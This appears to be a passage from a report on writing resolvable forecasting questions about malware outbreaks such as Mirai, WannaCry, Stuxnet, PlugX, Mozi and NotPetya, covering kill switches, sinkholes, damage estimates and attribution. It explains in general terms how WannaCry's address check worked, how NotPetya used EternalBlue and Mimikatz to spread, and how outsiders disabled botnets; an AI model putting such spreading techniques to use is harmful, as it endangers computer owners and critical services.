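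The objection is persuasive for any one botnet, because somebody could order it to stop and the police could try to find that person. It is much weaker for Mirai as a whole, because the authorities have shut down one botnet after another over ten years without being able to stop newcomers from building more from the same published code.

### What a question about "Mirai" could ask

Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in an American court in late 2017. Liu and Wang were still collecting Mirai samples in May 2018 and had found more than 1,000 command servers in all. A forecasting question written in summer 2017 about whether Mirai would still be active in May 2018 would therefore have resolved yes if "Mirai" meant the creators' code, but no if it meant the botnet they ran.

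A question writer could leave out the name and instead ask whether a telescope of 4.7 million addresses would detect an average of at least 50,000 addresses an hour scanning with the signature in May 2018. Anyone with the logs could check the answer without knowing who ran the botnets. But an operator can remove the signature with a small change to the code, so the count could fall to zero while the botnets grew. The question would then need a second test based on captured samples, with a rule for how much of the original code they must contain.

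Losing control of Mirai's code is different from losing control of the running copies. Mirai's creators have been unable to stop other people from using the code since about 30 September 2016. It is much less likely that there has ever been a large Mirai botnet that nobody could command, because an abandoned one would lose devices whenever people restarted them, and rivals would take many of the rest.

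## Kill switches and spread halted by outsiders

Each of Mirai's operators could stop a botnet from growing by switching off its loader. In some other outbreaks, the person who stopped the spread had no part in writing or running the malware. This does not prove that the creators had lost control, because they may have been able to stop the malware but preferred to let it run. Nor was the malware beyond everyone's control, since an outsider could stop it.

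### WannaCry's check for an unregistered address

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. It spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The outbreak began at about 8 am UTC on 12 May 2017, according to *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) by the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who wrote as MalwareTech. By early afternoon it had reached hospitals across the United Kingdom.

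Hutchins ran a copy on a test machine and saw it try to contact a long, random-looking web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to count infected machines, as he had done with several thousand other malware addresses over the previous year. This stopped most of the outbreak, which Halstead and Righetti say had begun about seven hours earlier.

Hutchins did not know at first what registering the address had done. An employee who read the code told him it had made the worm encrypt everyone's files, while another researcher wrote on Twitter that it had stopped the worm. To find out who was right, Hutchins ran the worm while the address was working, and nothing happened. He then blocked the address on his test machine and ran the worm again, and it encrypted his files.

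When a copy of WannaCry arrived on a new machine, it first tried to connect to the address. If the connection succeeded, the copy quit; otherwise it installed itself, looked for other machines to infect and encrypted files. Installed copies repeated the check whenever the computer restarted. Registering the address therefore stopped new copies worldwide without anyone sending them a command, but it did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted.

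Copies of the worm that could not reach the address kept running. Many companies let their computers reach the web only through an intermediary server called a proxy. *WannaCry* (2017), a year-end review by Kryptos Logic, the company Hutchins worked for, reproduces the worm's code, which tries to connect directly and ignores any proxy. The address would still have seemed unregistered from inside such a network. Some firewall operators and internet providers may also have blocked the address, which would have put their users at greater risk. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised administrators to make sure their machines could reach it without a proxy, or to set up a substitute inside their own networks.

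### What the sinkhole counted

Owning the address gave Kryptos Logic a sinkhole, a server that recorded connections from infected machines. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) gives a total of 416,989 connections by 19 May, excluding those from curious people who clicked links to the address. In an earlier report, about two weeks into the outbreak, Kryptos Logic counted about 727,000 IP addresses and estimated that the kill switch had stopped 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The note's total is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless it is a count of IP addresses rather than connections.

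Most of these figures count copies of WannaCry that did no damage. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher quoted by Newswise, pointed out that the malware quit on any machine that reached the kill-switch address. Kryptos Logic estimated that WannaCry had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines before the address was registered and had reached another 2 to 3 million afterwards without encrypting anything. It presumed that the widely reported figure of 200,000 affected computers came from its own sinkhole, which would mean that news reports were largely counting machines whose files had not been encrypted.

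The connections continued for years. By December 2017 the sinkhole had received about 900 million and was receiving at least 100 million more a month. A year later, according to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*, it received more than 17 million in one week, equivalent to about 74 million a month, from over 630,000 IP addresses. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 report for the antivirus company Sophos, quotes about 60 million for June 2019.

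The early connections also show that the worm was still spreading. Some came from machines infected before the registration, which contacted the address each time they restarted, but Kryptos Logic concluded in May 2017 that most came from new infections and reinfections. A copy that reached the address quit before it could infect anything, so these infections must have come from other copies, probably on networks where the address was unreachable.

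The halt also depended on keeping the sinkhole running. In the first days, attackers flooded it with traffic from a Mirai botnet and then from other sources. If the sinkhole had failed, newly arrived copies would have spread and encrypted files. Kryptos Logic later moved the address to Cloudflare for protection.

### Versions without the check

Hutchins warned the day after the outbreak that he had stopped only one version, and that its authors could remove the check and try again. On 14 May the researcher Matt Suiche reported a version that checked a different address (msuiche, *WannaCry*, 2017). He registered that address, which stopped about 10,000 machines from spreading that version. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes a third address, which the company registered the next day. Kryptos Logic suspected that someone with basic skills had edited the original file, and noted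 that the same person could just as easily have removed the check.

A file with no kill-switch check appeared on a public malware-scanning service on 14 May. Its spreading code worked, but it could not encrypt anything because the archive containing the encryption program was damaged. Nobody had yet seen it infect a real victim, and Suiche treated it as a false alarm.

That file became the most common form of WannaCry in Sophos's data. According to Mackenzie, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' machines in the last three months of 2018, involving 12,481 different files. The damaged file accounted for 29% of the attempts, while the original WannaCry appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8% of the attempts. All of them bypassed the check and had a damaged archive. Someone had edited the finished program without recompiling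 it from source code, which suggests that the original authors were not responsible.

These altered files make the sinkhole's later figures harder to interpret. In about half of them, someone had removed or changed the address. The others seem to have kept the original address but ignored the result of the check. Those copies could have contacted the sinkhole and kept spreading, so some of the 60 million connections in June 2019 may have come from copies the kill switch did not stop.

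After one group of outsiders halted WannaCry, another released altered versions that the kill switch could not stop. These versions gave some protection against the original, because it skipped machines that already had WannaCry. Neither group needed anything from WannaCry's creators, who by then had no more control over edited copies of their program than Mirai's creators had over theirs.

### Why the check was there

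Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. It may have been a deliberate kill switch in case the worm spread too far, but Hutchins thought it was more likely a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test systems answer every request for a web address, so malware can detect them by requesting an unregistered address and seeing whether it gets an answer. A program called Necurs tries five random addresses for this reason and quits if they all give the same answer. WannaCry used one fixed address, so registering it made every copy that could reach it behave as if it were on a test system.

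Mackenzie also favoured this explanation. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither theory satisfactory. Researchers often register addresses they find in malware, so someone was bound to register this one quickly. There were also much better ways to build a kill switch or detect a test system.

If the check was a kill switch, the creators had a way to stop most of the spread and did not use it for seven hours. If it was meant to avoid analysis, they may have had the same power without realising it.

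### Stuxnet's stop date

Stuxnet's creators set an end date for its spread before they released it, and on 24 June 2012 the worm stopped copying itself to USB sticks. Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) cites Symantec's Liam O Murchu as explaining that each copy checked the date on the machine it was running on. The limit therefore worked without a command server or an internet connection, though a copy on a machine with the wrong date would have stopped too early or too late. It still worked after July 2010, when Symantec redirected traffic away from Stuxnet's command servers and cut the creators off from the infected machines.

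Accounts differ on how much of Stuxnet's spread stopped on that date. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* mentions only an end to the routines that infected USB sticks, whereas McDonald and colleagues list the date as the end of all infection by the later versions. Either way, copies already on a machine kept running. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that Stuxnet was "more like neutered, rather than dead", because it would continue to sabotage any centrifuges it had already reached.

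The researcher Peter Kleissner later acquired two of Stuxnet's command domains and found at least 153 machines still infected in 2013 and 2014. The Register's *Super Stuxnet's SCADA slaves* (2015) reports that six of those machines had links to industrial control systems. Symantec had identified about 100,000 infected computers in 2010. The stop date cannot explain most of the difference, because it did not remove the worm from any machine. Byres thought antivirus software had largely ended the spread within a month of Stuxnet's discovery.

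The date also did not stop other people from using the same methods. *Stuxnet Exploits Still Alive & Well* (Higgins, 2014) reported that Kaspersky detected 50 million attacks between November 2013 and June 2014 through one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had used.

Stuxnet's stop date is good evidence that the authors did not want it to spread indefinitely. Kaspersky's Costin Raiu, quoted by SecurityWeek, thought they probably planned to have retired or replaced it by then. The first known version supports this, because its stop date was 4 July 2009, 12 days after the authors compiled its successor. But a limit three years away left plenty of time for the worm to spread too far, and the authors could not bring the date forward once they had lost their servers.

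### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, has been in use since at least 2008. In 2020 a Chinese group known as Mustang Panda released a version that copies itself to USB sticks. It infects the next computer when someone clicks a disguised shortcut on the stick, so by Spafford's definition it is not quite a worm. It spread around the world, and its operators stopped using the server that infected machines contacted for commands. According to SecurityWeek, the French security company Sekoia thought they had probably stopped because they could not manage so many machines, but nobody has confirmed this.

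In September 2023 Sekoia took over the server's IP address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), the Sekoia researchers' account, reported that 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses contacted the server each day, and more than 2.5 million over six months. The worm doesn't assign ID numbers to the machines it infects, so the larger total could count the same machines many times. SecurityWeek's figure of 20,000 new infections a day could likewise partly reflect old infections appearing under new addresses.

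Whoever held that address could also command the machines. Unlike Conficker, this version of PlugX did not require a digital signature on its orders, and it already contained a command to delete itself. Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply from the server could trigger that command. They also wrote a program that could clean any infected USB stick plugged in at the time, but this was more intrusive because it altered files on the stick. Neither method could reach isolated computers or unplugged sticks, and the researchers called the worm's spread "nearly unstoppable".

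Sekoia was unsure of its legal right to delete software from strangers' computers, so it left the decision to national authorities. The Paris prosecutor's office started removals on 18 July 2024, with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records, 22 expressed interest in removals and ten carried them out. The operation sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses, or about 11 per address. This may be because many machines shared an address, or because USB sticks carrying the worm reinfected machines that had already been cleaned.

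In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants, starting in August 2024. When the last one expired on 3 January 2025, it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The French-led operation included 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the number that had contacted the sinkhole each day. In a December 2024 update quoted by The Hacker News (2024), Sekoia said the small number was unsurprising because the countries that asked for removals were not the most heavily infected and some had included only certain networks or addresses.

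### The unexplained end of Mozi

The Mozi botnet had infected more than 1.5 million routers, cameras and similar devices since 2019. Antoniuk reports in *A ‘kill switch’ deliberately shut down notorious Mozi botnet, researchers say* that China arrested the botnet's creators in 2021. It survived, and the security company ESET still tracked more than 200,000 infected devices in 2023.

That August, Mozi's activity collapsed, first in India and a week later in China. According to ESET's site WeLiveSecurity, someone had sent the devices an update over the botnet's peer-to-peer network. The update replaced Mozi with a version that could start itself after a reboot but could no longer communicate over the network. It carried a valid signature, so whoever sent it had the creators' private key or the help of someone who did. ESET suggested that the sender was either the creators or Chinese police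 who had forced them to cooperate.

For the two years between the arrest of Mozi's creators and August 2023, someone probably had the key needed to update the botnet and could have stopped most of it with one update. Mozi could easily have seemed unstoppable during that time, because it had no central server to seize and had kept running after the arrest.

### What a halt by outsiders proves

WannaCry's creators could have registered the address at any time before Hutchins did. They may not have known what registering it would do, may have feared that it would identify them, or may have been happy for the worm to spread. Their silence is consistent with all three explanations, so Hutchins's success does not show that they were unable to stop the worm.

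The way outsiders stop a program is more informative about whether its creators could have stopped it. The PlugX removals used a command that its creators had built in, and police removed Emotet through its operators' own servers, so the operators could have done much the same while they still controlled the servers. The Morris worm had no such mechanism, so administrators had to remove it machine by machine, which is much better evidence that its author could not have recalled it.

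Suppose forecasters answer two questions about an outbreak: will a third party halt most of its spread, and will the malware spread for 30 days before anyone halts it?

| Outbreak | Halted by a third party? | Spread for 30 days before a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, original version | Yes, mostly, after about seven hours | No |
| Stuxnet, later versions | No, the authors had set a stop date | Yes |
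| PlugX, USB version | No, removals reached only some machines | Yes |
| Mozi | Unknown | Yes |

WannaCry passes the third-party test and fails the duration test because Hutchins acted quickly. If nobody had registered the address for five weeks, the worm would have passed both tests, even though its creators would have had the same power to stop it. The duration result also depends on how the test is worded. If the test required only that copies still be contacting the address after 30 days, WannaCry would pass, because they were still doing so two years later.

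The duration test also can't distinguish creators who have lost control of an outbreak from creators who don't want to end it. Stuxnet spread for three years under a limit its creators had chosen, and Mozi's creators may have been content to let it run.

A better question would require evidence that the program's creators had tried to stop it and failed, or that the code gave them no way to stop it. Anonymous criminals are unlikely to announce a failed attempt, so in most malware cases the answer would depend on the code. Researchers with a copy could check whether it contained a deletion command, a stop date or a channel for updates, and whether the creators could still use any of them. For the original WannaCry, the question would resolve as "no", because its creators could have stopped most of its spread by registering one web address.

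## Putting a price on the damage

A question writer can ask whether a worm caused at least, say, $10 billion in damage, instead of asking who could have stopped it. Rules for AI already use thresholds like this. According to Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), California's SB 53 sets one at $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. But nobody can observe a worm's total cost, so people have to estimate it from a few victims' accounts and assumptions about everyone else. Estimates for the same worm can differ by a factor of ten or more.

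### What the Morris worm cost

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported on the Morris worm in *Computer Security* (1989). The report cites a Harvard researcher's estimate that the losses were between $100,000 and $10 million. The researcher had questioned users over the internet and thought the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers. GAO noted that the staff time spent on the worm probably differed from site to site.

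The bottom of the range is too low. Two government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time, which comes to $172,500 for those two sites alone.

eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) reports, citing court documents, that cleanup cost between $200 and $53,000 per site. Both laboratories' figures are above that range, perhaps because they counted more kinds of cost. Estimating a total from the range would require the number of sites and some idea of how many were near each end. For 500 sites, the total could be anywhere from $100,000 to $26.5 million.

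Later writers have made the numbers less reliable still. *The NSA versus Morris* (Botezatu, 2008) attributes to GAO a range of $10 million to $100 million, which multiplies GAO's low figure by 100 and its high figure by 10. The question of whether the worm cost more than $10 million would therefore be answered "no" using GAO's report and "yes" using this account of it.

### Figures without methods

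Published loss estimates for the worms of the early 2000s are much larger, and most are not based on any calculation. In an extreme case, Halstead and Righetti found that speakers and sources at a single congressional hearing in November 2003 put the cost of SoBig, which had spread by email that year, at anything from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the early figures came from consultancies that did not publish their methods and may have stood to gain from large numbers.

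Tom Johansmeyer, a former head of the insurance data company PCS, collected such figures in a database. In *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, published in The Loop, he explains that he included only events that cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars and affected more than one company. He left out the $1.4 billion breach at the credit agency Equifax because it affected only one company.

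Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer used the higher figure, partly to show that cyber losses are smaller than many people argue, even by high estimates. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it makes the database a poor source for settling disputed figures. It lists $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, another email worm. Johansmeyer doubts the quality of the data, and Halstead and Righetti consider both figures substantial overestimates.

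Legal and published figures for a worm's damage can differ widely. The creator of the email worm Melissa accepted in a plea agreement that it had caused more than $80 million in damage, while a source in the database gives more than $1 billion without a calculation. Both figures could be correct, because the agreement set only a minimum, but a resolver deciding whether the damage exceeded $500 million would have to choose between them.

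### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya was a destructive worm aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. Russian military intelligence officers wrote it and planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms widely used for tax reporting. They released the worm through the back door on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry.

NotPetya could enter unpatched Windows computers inside a company's network with EternalBlue, a leaked American intelligence tool that WannaCry had used. It also carried Mimikatz, which extracts administrators' passwords from an infected computer's memory. Those passwords let it enter patched computers too, so one unpatched machine could expose the rest of the network.

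The worm made whole disks unreadable and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The drug company Merck lost so much production that it borrowed vaccines from the US national stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

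### From $1.8 billion to $9.1 billion

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), by three economists at the US Federal Reserve, gives the most detailed estimate of NotPetya's cost. They searched company filings and thousands of news articles for firms that the worm had hit directly, and found eight with usable data. These firms reported total costs of $1.8 billion, including $670 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk.

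These costs combine repairs with lost sales. Nuance, which provides transcription services to hospitals, reported spending $24 million to restore its systems and losing $68 million in revenue. The figures rose as companies learned more. In late 2017, when FedEx was still reporting a loss of $300 million, the Council on Foreign Relations cited a running total of $1.2 billion from the security company Cybereason.

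The economists then estimated what the attack had cost the eight companies' customers. Suppose two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, but one ships its goods with Maersk and the other with a rival that NotPetya did not hit. If the first firm's profits fall after the attack and the second firm's do not, the difference is an estimate of the harm to the first.

Crosignani and colleagues identified 233 such customers and compared them with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 percentage points of their assets relative to the other firms, so a customer with $1 billion in assets would have made $13 million less. Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. This supports the idea that missing deliveries caused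 the losses. The eight companies' own suppliers showed no significant loss.

The economists used the 1.3-point fall to estimate lost profits at $7.3 billion, a figure they call conservative. Adding the $1.8 billion in direct costs brings the total to $9.1 billion.

The economists seem to have turned the 1.3-point fall into $7.3 billion by applying it to the customers' profits, although they had measured it as a share of assets. Judging by the paper's summary figures, the customers made about $560 billion a year in profits, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. Applied to assets, the fall would come to about $118 billion a year. That is hardly credible, because the largest quarter of the customers held about four-fifths of the assets, and an average across firms of all sizes may not apply to very large ones. The $7.3 billion figure is more believable, but it depends heavily on how the economists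 converted a percentage into dollars.

The measured fall is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, which by the same arithmetic would put the customers' losses between $0.7 billion and $14 billion. An earlier version of the estimate was much higher. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) describes a federal study that appears to be the paper's first version. The $7.3 billion comes from the July 2021 revision.

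### What the estimate counts twice or misses

Halstead and Righetti point out that a company's loss is not always a loss to the economy. If customers who cannot buy from Merck buy from a competitor, the competitor's gain offsets part of Merck's loss. Such gains may also have raised the profits of the unaffected firms in the comparison, making the affected firms look worse off than they were. Some sales were only delayed. The skincare company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales had moved into the next quarter, which seems to account for most of the $43 million in costs that the economists list for it.

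Other omissions make the estimate too low. Crosignani and colleagues left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies, hospitals and privately held companies. Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti raised the total to roughly $17 billion by adjusting for the missing infections and for lower incomes in Ukraine. They could not tell how far the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and settled on about $10 billion.

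They also made a rougher estimate from Ukraine's losses. The country's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. Dividing this by an estimated 500,000 Ukrainian infections gives about $1,100 per infection. They then assumed that the cost of an infection rises in proportion to a country's income per person. Germany's income per person was 17 times Ukraine's, so a German infection would have cost about $19,000. Adding up the costs for all the affected countries gives about $2.6 billion.

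This method avoids counting sales that moved to competitors, but its inputs are weak. The infection count comes from an anonymous expert who extrapolated from cases he had worked on, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called the calculations of the country's losses "all rather arbitrary". The result also looks too low. The eight companies' $1.8 billion and Ukraine's $560 million total almost $2.4 billion, which leaves little for all other victims. Halstead and Righetti reasonably give more weight to the economists' estimate.

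### WannaCry's cost

No one seems to have made a rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so Halstead and Righetti approximated it from NotPetya's. They took NotPetya's cost per infection as $17,000 and multiplied it by 230,000 WannaCry infections, which gives about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. It encrypted mainly data files, and some victims could recover them without paying.

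The calculation mixes two totals for NotPetya. The $17,000 per infection matches $11.3 billion, the economists' estimate in 2023 dollars, divided by 664,000 infections. But the same table gives NotPetya's damage as $10 billion, which would mean $15,000 per infection and about $3.5 billion for WannaCry. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, though it could change the answer to a question whose threshold falls between the two estimates.

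Their other method starts from an estimate by Ghafur and colleagues that WannaCry cost hospitals and other specialist care in the English health service about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti scaled this up to the whole health service and then to the world, and got around $1 billion, but they have little confidence in the assumptions. The British health department estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. If WannaCry cost the world economy the same share of its income as it cost the health service of its budget, global damage would be $4.4 billion based on the £6 million estimate, or $68 billion based on the £92 million one.

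Halstead and Righetti consider $1 billion to $4 billion a credible range for the damage from WannaCry. Published figures of $4 billion and $8 billion both go back to Cyence, a cyber insurance company, but the pair could not find its calculations. A case study of NotPetya by Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) also gives about $4 billion for WannaCry. This matches the top of Halstead and Righetti's range but is only weak support for it, because Cyence's method is unknown.

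The totals in Johansmeyer's database are much higher. The Irregular Warfare Initiative puts the combined cost of WannaCry, NotPetya and an earlier email worm called Yaha at about $40 billion, adjusted for inflation. GovAI's estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya total $11 billion to $14 billion, so the database's figures are probably too high. Otherwise, Yaha would have been the most expensive of the three.

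### A forecast about a $10 billion worm

In 2025 Halstead, Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters and experts how likely it was that at least one worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data would cause $10 billion or more in economic damage in 2026. Thirteen "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and eight cybersecurity experts, two of whom completed only a shorter version of the survey, took part in July and August.

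Respondents first assumed that AI would improve no further. They then assumed that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop "elite exploits" within three months. These attack tools, like EternalBlue, can take control of more than ten million computers without their users doing anything. By default, respondents also assumed that anyone could download the models and use them without safeguards.

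Under the second assumption, the median expert's probability rose about 3.5-fold to 41%, which implies an original figure of about 12%. The median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%. Both groups evidently thought the difficulty of writing such exploits was holding back very damaging worms.

The sample was small, and the researchers chose experts partly because they were easy to reach. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report. The survey came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 2026 model that was far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti did not think the second assumption had come true, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they considered the respondents' forecasts of when it would come true too conservative.

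The researchers did not plan to score the forecasts, and they acknowledge that they had asked about extreme events "without clear resolvability". If 2026 ends without a major worm, the answer is "no" by any method, but a worm as damaging as NotPetya would make the answer harder to determine. From 2009 to 2025, either one worm cost $10 billion or none did, depending on how one counts, so a forecaster could start from a rate of about 6% a year or from zero.

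### Did NotPetya cost $10 billion?

The widely quoted estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, exactly the survey's threshold. It comes from Tom Bossert, then a White House adviser, and Halstead and Righetti found no public calculation behind it. The estimates with a known basis fall both above and below that amount.

| Basis of the estimate | NotPetya's cost | At least $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|
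| Losses companies had reported by late 2017 (Council on Foreign Relations) | $1.2 billion | No |
| Eight companies' direct losses (Crosignani and colleagues) | $1.8 billion | No |
| Scaled up from Ukraine's loss (Halstead and Righetti) | $2.6 billion | No |
| Direct and customers' losses, in 2017 dollars | $9.1 billion | No |
| The same losses, in 2023 dollars | $11.3 billion | Yes |
| The same losses, in 2026 dollars | $12.4 billion | Yes |
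| Adjusted for victims the economists left out (Halstead and Righetti) | $17 billion | Yes |

If only direct losses count, the answer is "no". If customers' losses count as well, adjusting for inflation is enough to change the answer from "no" to "yes". Someone writing the question in 2017 would presumably have meant 2017 dollars, but a resolver could easily take a figure from a later report without noticing that it used a different year's dollars. Even specialists can mix up the years. Halstead and Righetti describe Ukraine's $560 million as 2023 dollars in one place and 2024 dollars in another.

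Even a reliable total of the damage would be a poor measure of how much control was lost. Morris could not recall his worm, yet it probably cost no more than a few million dollars. Conficker left millions of infected machines that nobody could command, but those machines did comparatively little harm. NotPetya was expensive largely because its authors built it to destroy data. Halstead and Righetti think a substantial part of its damage may have been accidental, but no estimate separates the intended harm from the accidental harm.

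A dollar threshold also gives more weight to rich victims. Ukraine had about three-quarters of NotPetya's infections, and an official there said it had disabled about 10% of the country's computers, half of them permanently. Yet when Ukraine's $560 million is added to the economists' $9.1 billion, it makes up only about 6% of the total. A worm that stayed inside a poor country could do enormous harm there without coming near $10 billion.

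### Making a damage threshold usable

Naming a source, as Metaculus recommends, removes much of this ambiguity, but the question must also specify a version and a date. If a question about NotPetya had relied on the federal economists' work, it would have resolved as "yes" under the $15 billion estimate that Roland reported in 2020 and as "no" under the revision a year later. The question also needs a fallback in case nobody publishes a careful estimate, as happened with WannaCry.

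The method of estimating damage matters as much as the source, so the criteria should state whose losses count, whether customers' losses and delayed sales are included, and which year's dollars apply. Direct losses are easier to check than losses further down the supply chain because estimating them does not require a statistical comparison with other firms. They are also much smaller, so a question that uses them needs a lower threshold.

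Setting the threshold far from the likely estimates helps avoid disputes. Every figure in the table would give a "yes" at $1 billion and a "no" at $100 billion. But nobody knows how much a future worm will cost, and a threshold that suits one outbreak can be awkward for another. WannaCry's credible range starts at about $1 billion, so a threshold of that amount would have given a clear answer for NotPetya but left WannaCry open to dispute.

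Insured losses could be used instead of estimates of total economic damage. PCS already calculates industry-wide totals for catastrophes, according to The Loop, and insurers have records of their payouts. These totals would leave out uninsured victims, including many public bodies, and claims can take years to settle. The totals would also rise as more companies bought cover, even if worms became no more damaging. The threshold would therefore have to be set for the insurance market at the time rather than copied from an estimate of total damage.

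Another option is to add up the losses that companies report. A forecasting question could be whether listed companies will attribute at least $1 billion in direct losses (in dollars of the attack year) to a single worm in accounts published by the end of the year after the attack. The question would probably have resolved "yes" for NotPetya, because four American companies, Merck, FedEx, Mondelez and Nuance, together reported more than $1.3 billion in losses. It could have resolved "no" for WannaCry even if the total cost was $4 billion, because losses at hospitals and other public bodies, which are not listed companies, would not count.

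## Declaring an outbreak and naming its author

A forecasting question about a worm can't be resolved until someone publicly reports the outbreak, and some questions also require the name of whoever caused it. The first report often comes within days, but attribution, a public finding of who wrote or released the malware, is much less predictable. Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya after four days, the United States took almost eight months to do the same, and no government has officially admitted to making Stuxnet.

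### Who raises the alarm

Antivirus companies are often the first to name a worm, because they collect samples and need names for them. They don't always choose the same name. Conficker was also known as Downup, Downadup and Kido, so a question about any of these should list the others.

Computer emergency response teams gather reports of attacks and advise administrators on protecting their systems. The US Defense Department's research agency founded the first one, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm. According to Scientific American's *Code Red*, CERT issued a warning in 2001 about the Code Red worm, which attacked Microsoft's web server software. CERT expected the worm to start spreading again at midnight GMT on 1 August and thought it would probably reach nearly all vulnerable machines by the next day.

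Governments also issue warnings. At a White House (2017) press briefing, Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security said American officials learned of WannaCry first from partners in the Asia-Pacific region and then from Europe. They knew it was serious when it hit the British health service. By nine that evening, Manfra had more than 30 companies on calls, and officials published a technical alert overnight. By her account, they acted on reports from people they trusted, and she mentioned no minimum number of infections required before they could act.

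The response to Conficker was slower and less official. Researchers told the FBI, the Pentagon and other agencies about the worm through personal contacts, without coordinating with each other. The Rendon Group considered these contacts inadequate and recommended a formal procedure for alerting the government. The Conficker Working Group announced its existence on 12 February 2009, 12 weeks after the worm appeared. On the same day, Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's creator, and the reward got far more attention than the group's announcement.

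No organisation is responsible for declaring that software is out of control, and there is no agreed threshold for doing so. The Rendon Group quotes a *New Scientist* article from June 2009 that described Conficker as "already out of control" by 9 am on 21 November 2008, when 115,000 infected computers an hour were contacting a network telescope. That is almost exactly the peak that Aben measured. But at that point Conficker's author was about to gain command of a huge botnet. Infected machines would start checking the daily list of domain names on 26 November, and the defenders had not yet blocked any of those domains.

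Courts rule much later, if at all, and on a narrower issue. The jury that convicted Morris did not have to decide whether the worm had escaped his control.

### When each outbreak got a name and an author

| Case | Release | Discovery | First public alarm | First credible naming of an author | Official attribution or conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | Same night | 3 November 1988 | Within days | Conviction in 1990, upheld in 1991 |
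| Conficker | 20–21 November 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 22 November 2008 | 2019, press report blaming Ukrainian criminals | None known for writing the worm |
| Stuxnet | By November 2007 | June 2010 | July 2010 | 2012, press report citing unnamed officials | None |
| Mirai | 1 August 2016 | By 31 August 2016 | September 2016 | 18 January 2017 | Guilty pleas on 8 December 2017 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Same day | Same day | June 2017 | UK minister on 27 October 2017, US on 18 December 2017 |
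| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Same day | Same day | 1 July 2017 | Ukraine on 1 July 2017, UK and US on 15 February 2018 |

Some of these dates depend on which version or event is counted. Stuxnet's release date is the date of the earliest known sample, but the version that spread widely came out in June 2009. The first alarm over Mirai could be dated to the reports of late August 2016, but few people outside the security industry noticed the botnet until the September attacks.

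An outbreak can be announced quickly even when its author is hard to identify. Microsoft issued an alert about Conficker within two days, but investigators spent years looking for its author. Mirai took longer to attract attention, yet a journalist named two of its creators within six months.

In 2012, the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Many experts accept this, and it fits the choice of target. A forecasting question on whether the two countries built the worm would still be unresolved if it required an official admission, but would have resolved "yes" two years after the worm's discovery if a major newspaper's report were enough.

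### Mirai's creators and Conficker's

Brian Krebs investigated Mirai after it attacked his website, and in January 2017 he named Paras Jha and Josiah White as its likely co-authors. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), they had founded a company that protected customers from denial-of-service attacks. The Justice Department announced that both men and a third, Dalton Norman, had pleaded guilty on 8 December, 324 days after Krebs's article. It unsealed the pleas on 12 December. If a question about whether they had pleaded guilty had closed on 10 December, the correct answer would have been "yes", but almost nobody could have known it.

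Antonakakis and colleagues date the arrest of the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker to 23 February 2017. That attack used a variant of the published Mirai code, so a question about "an arrest over Mirai" could have resolved more than nine months before its creators pleaded guilty.

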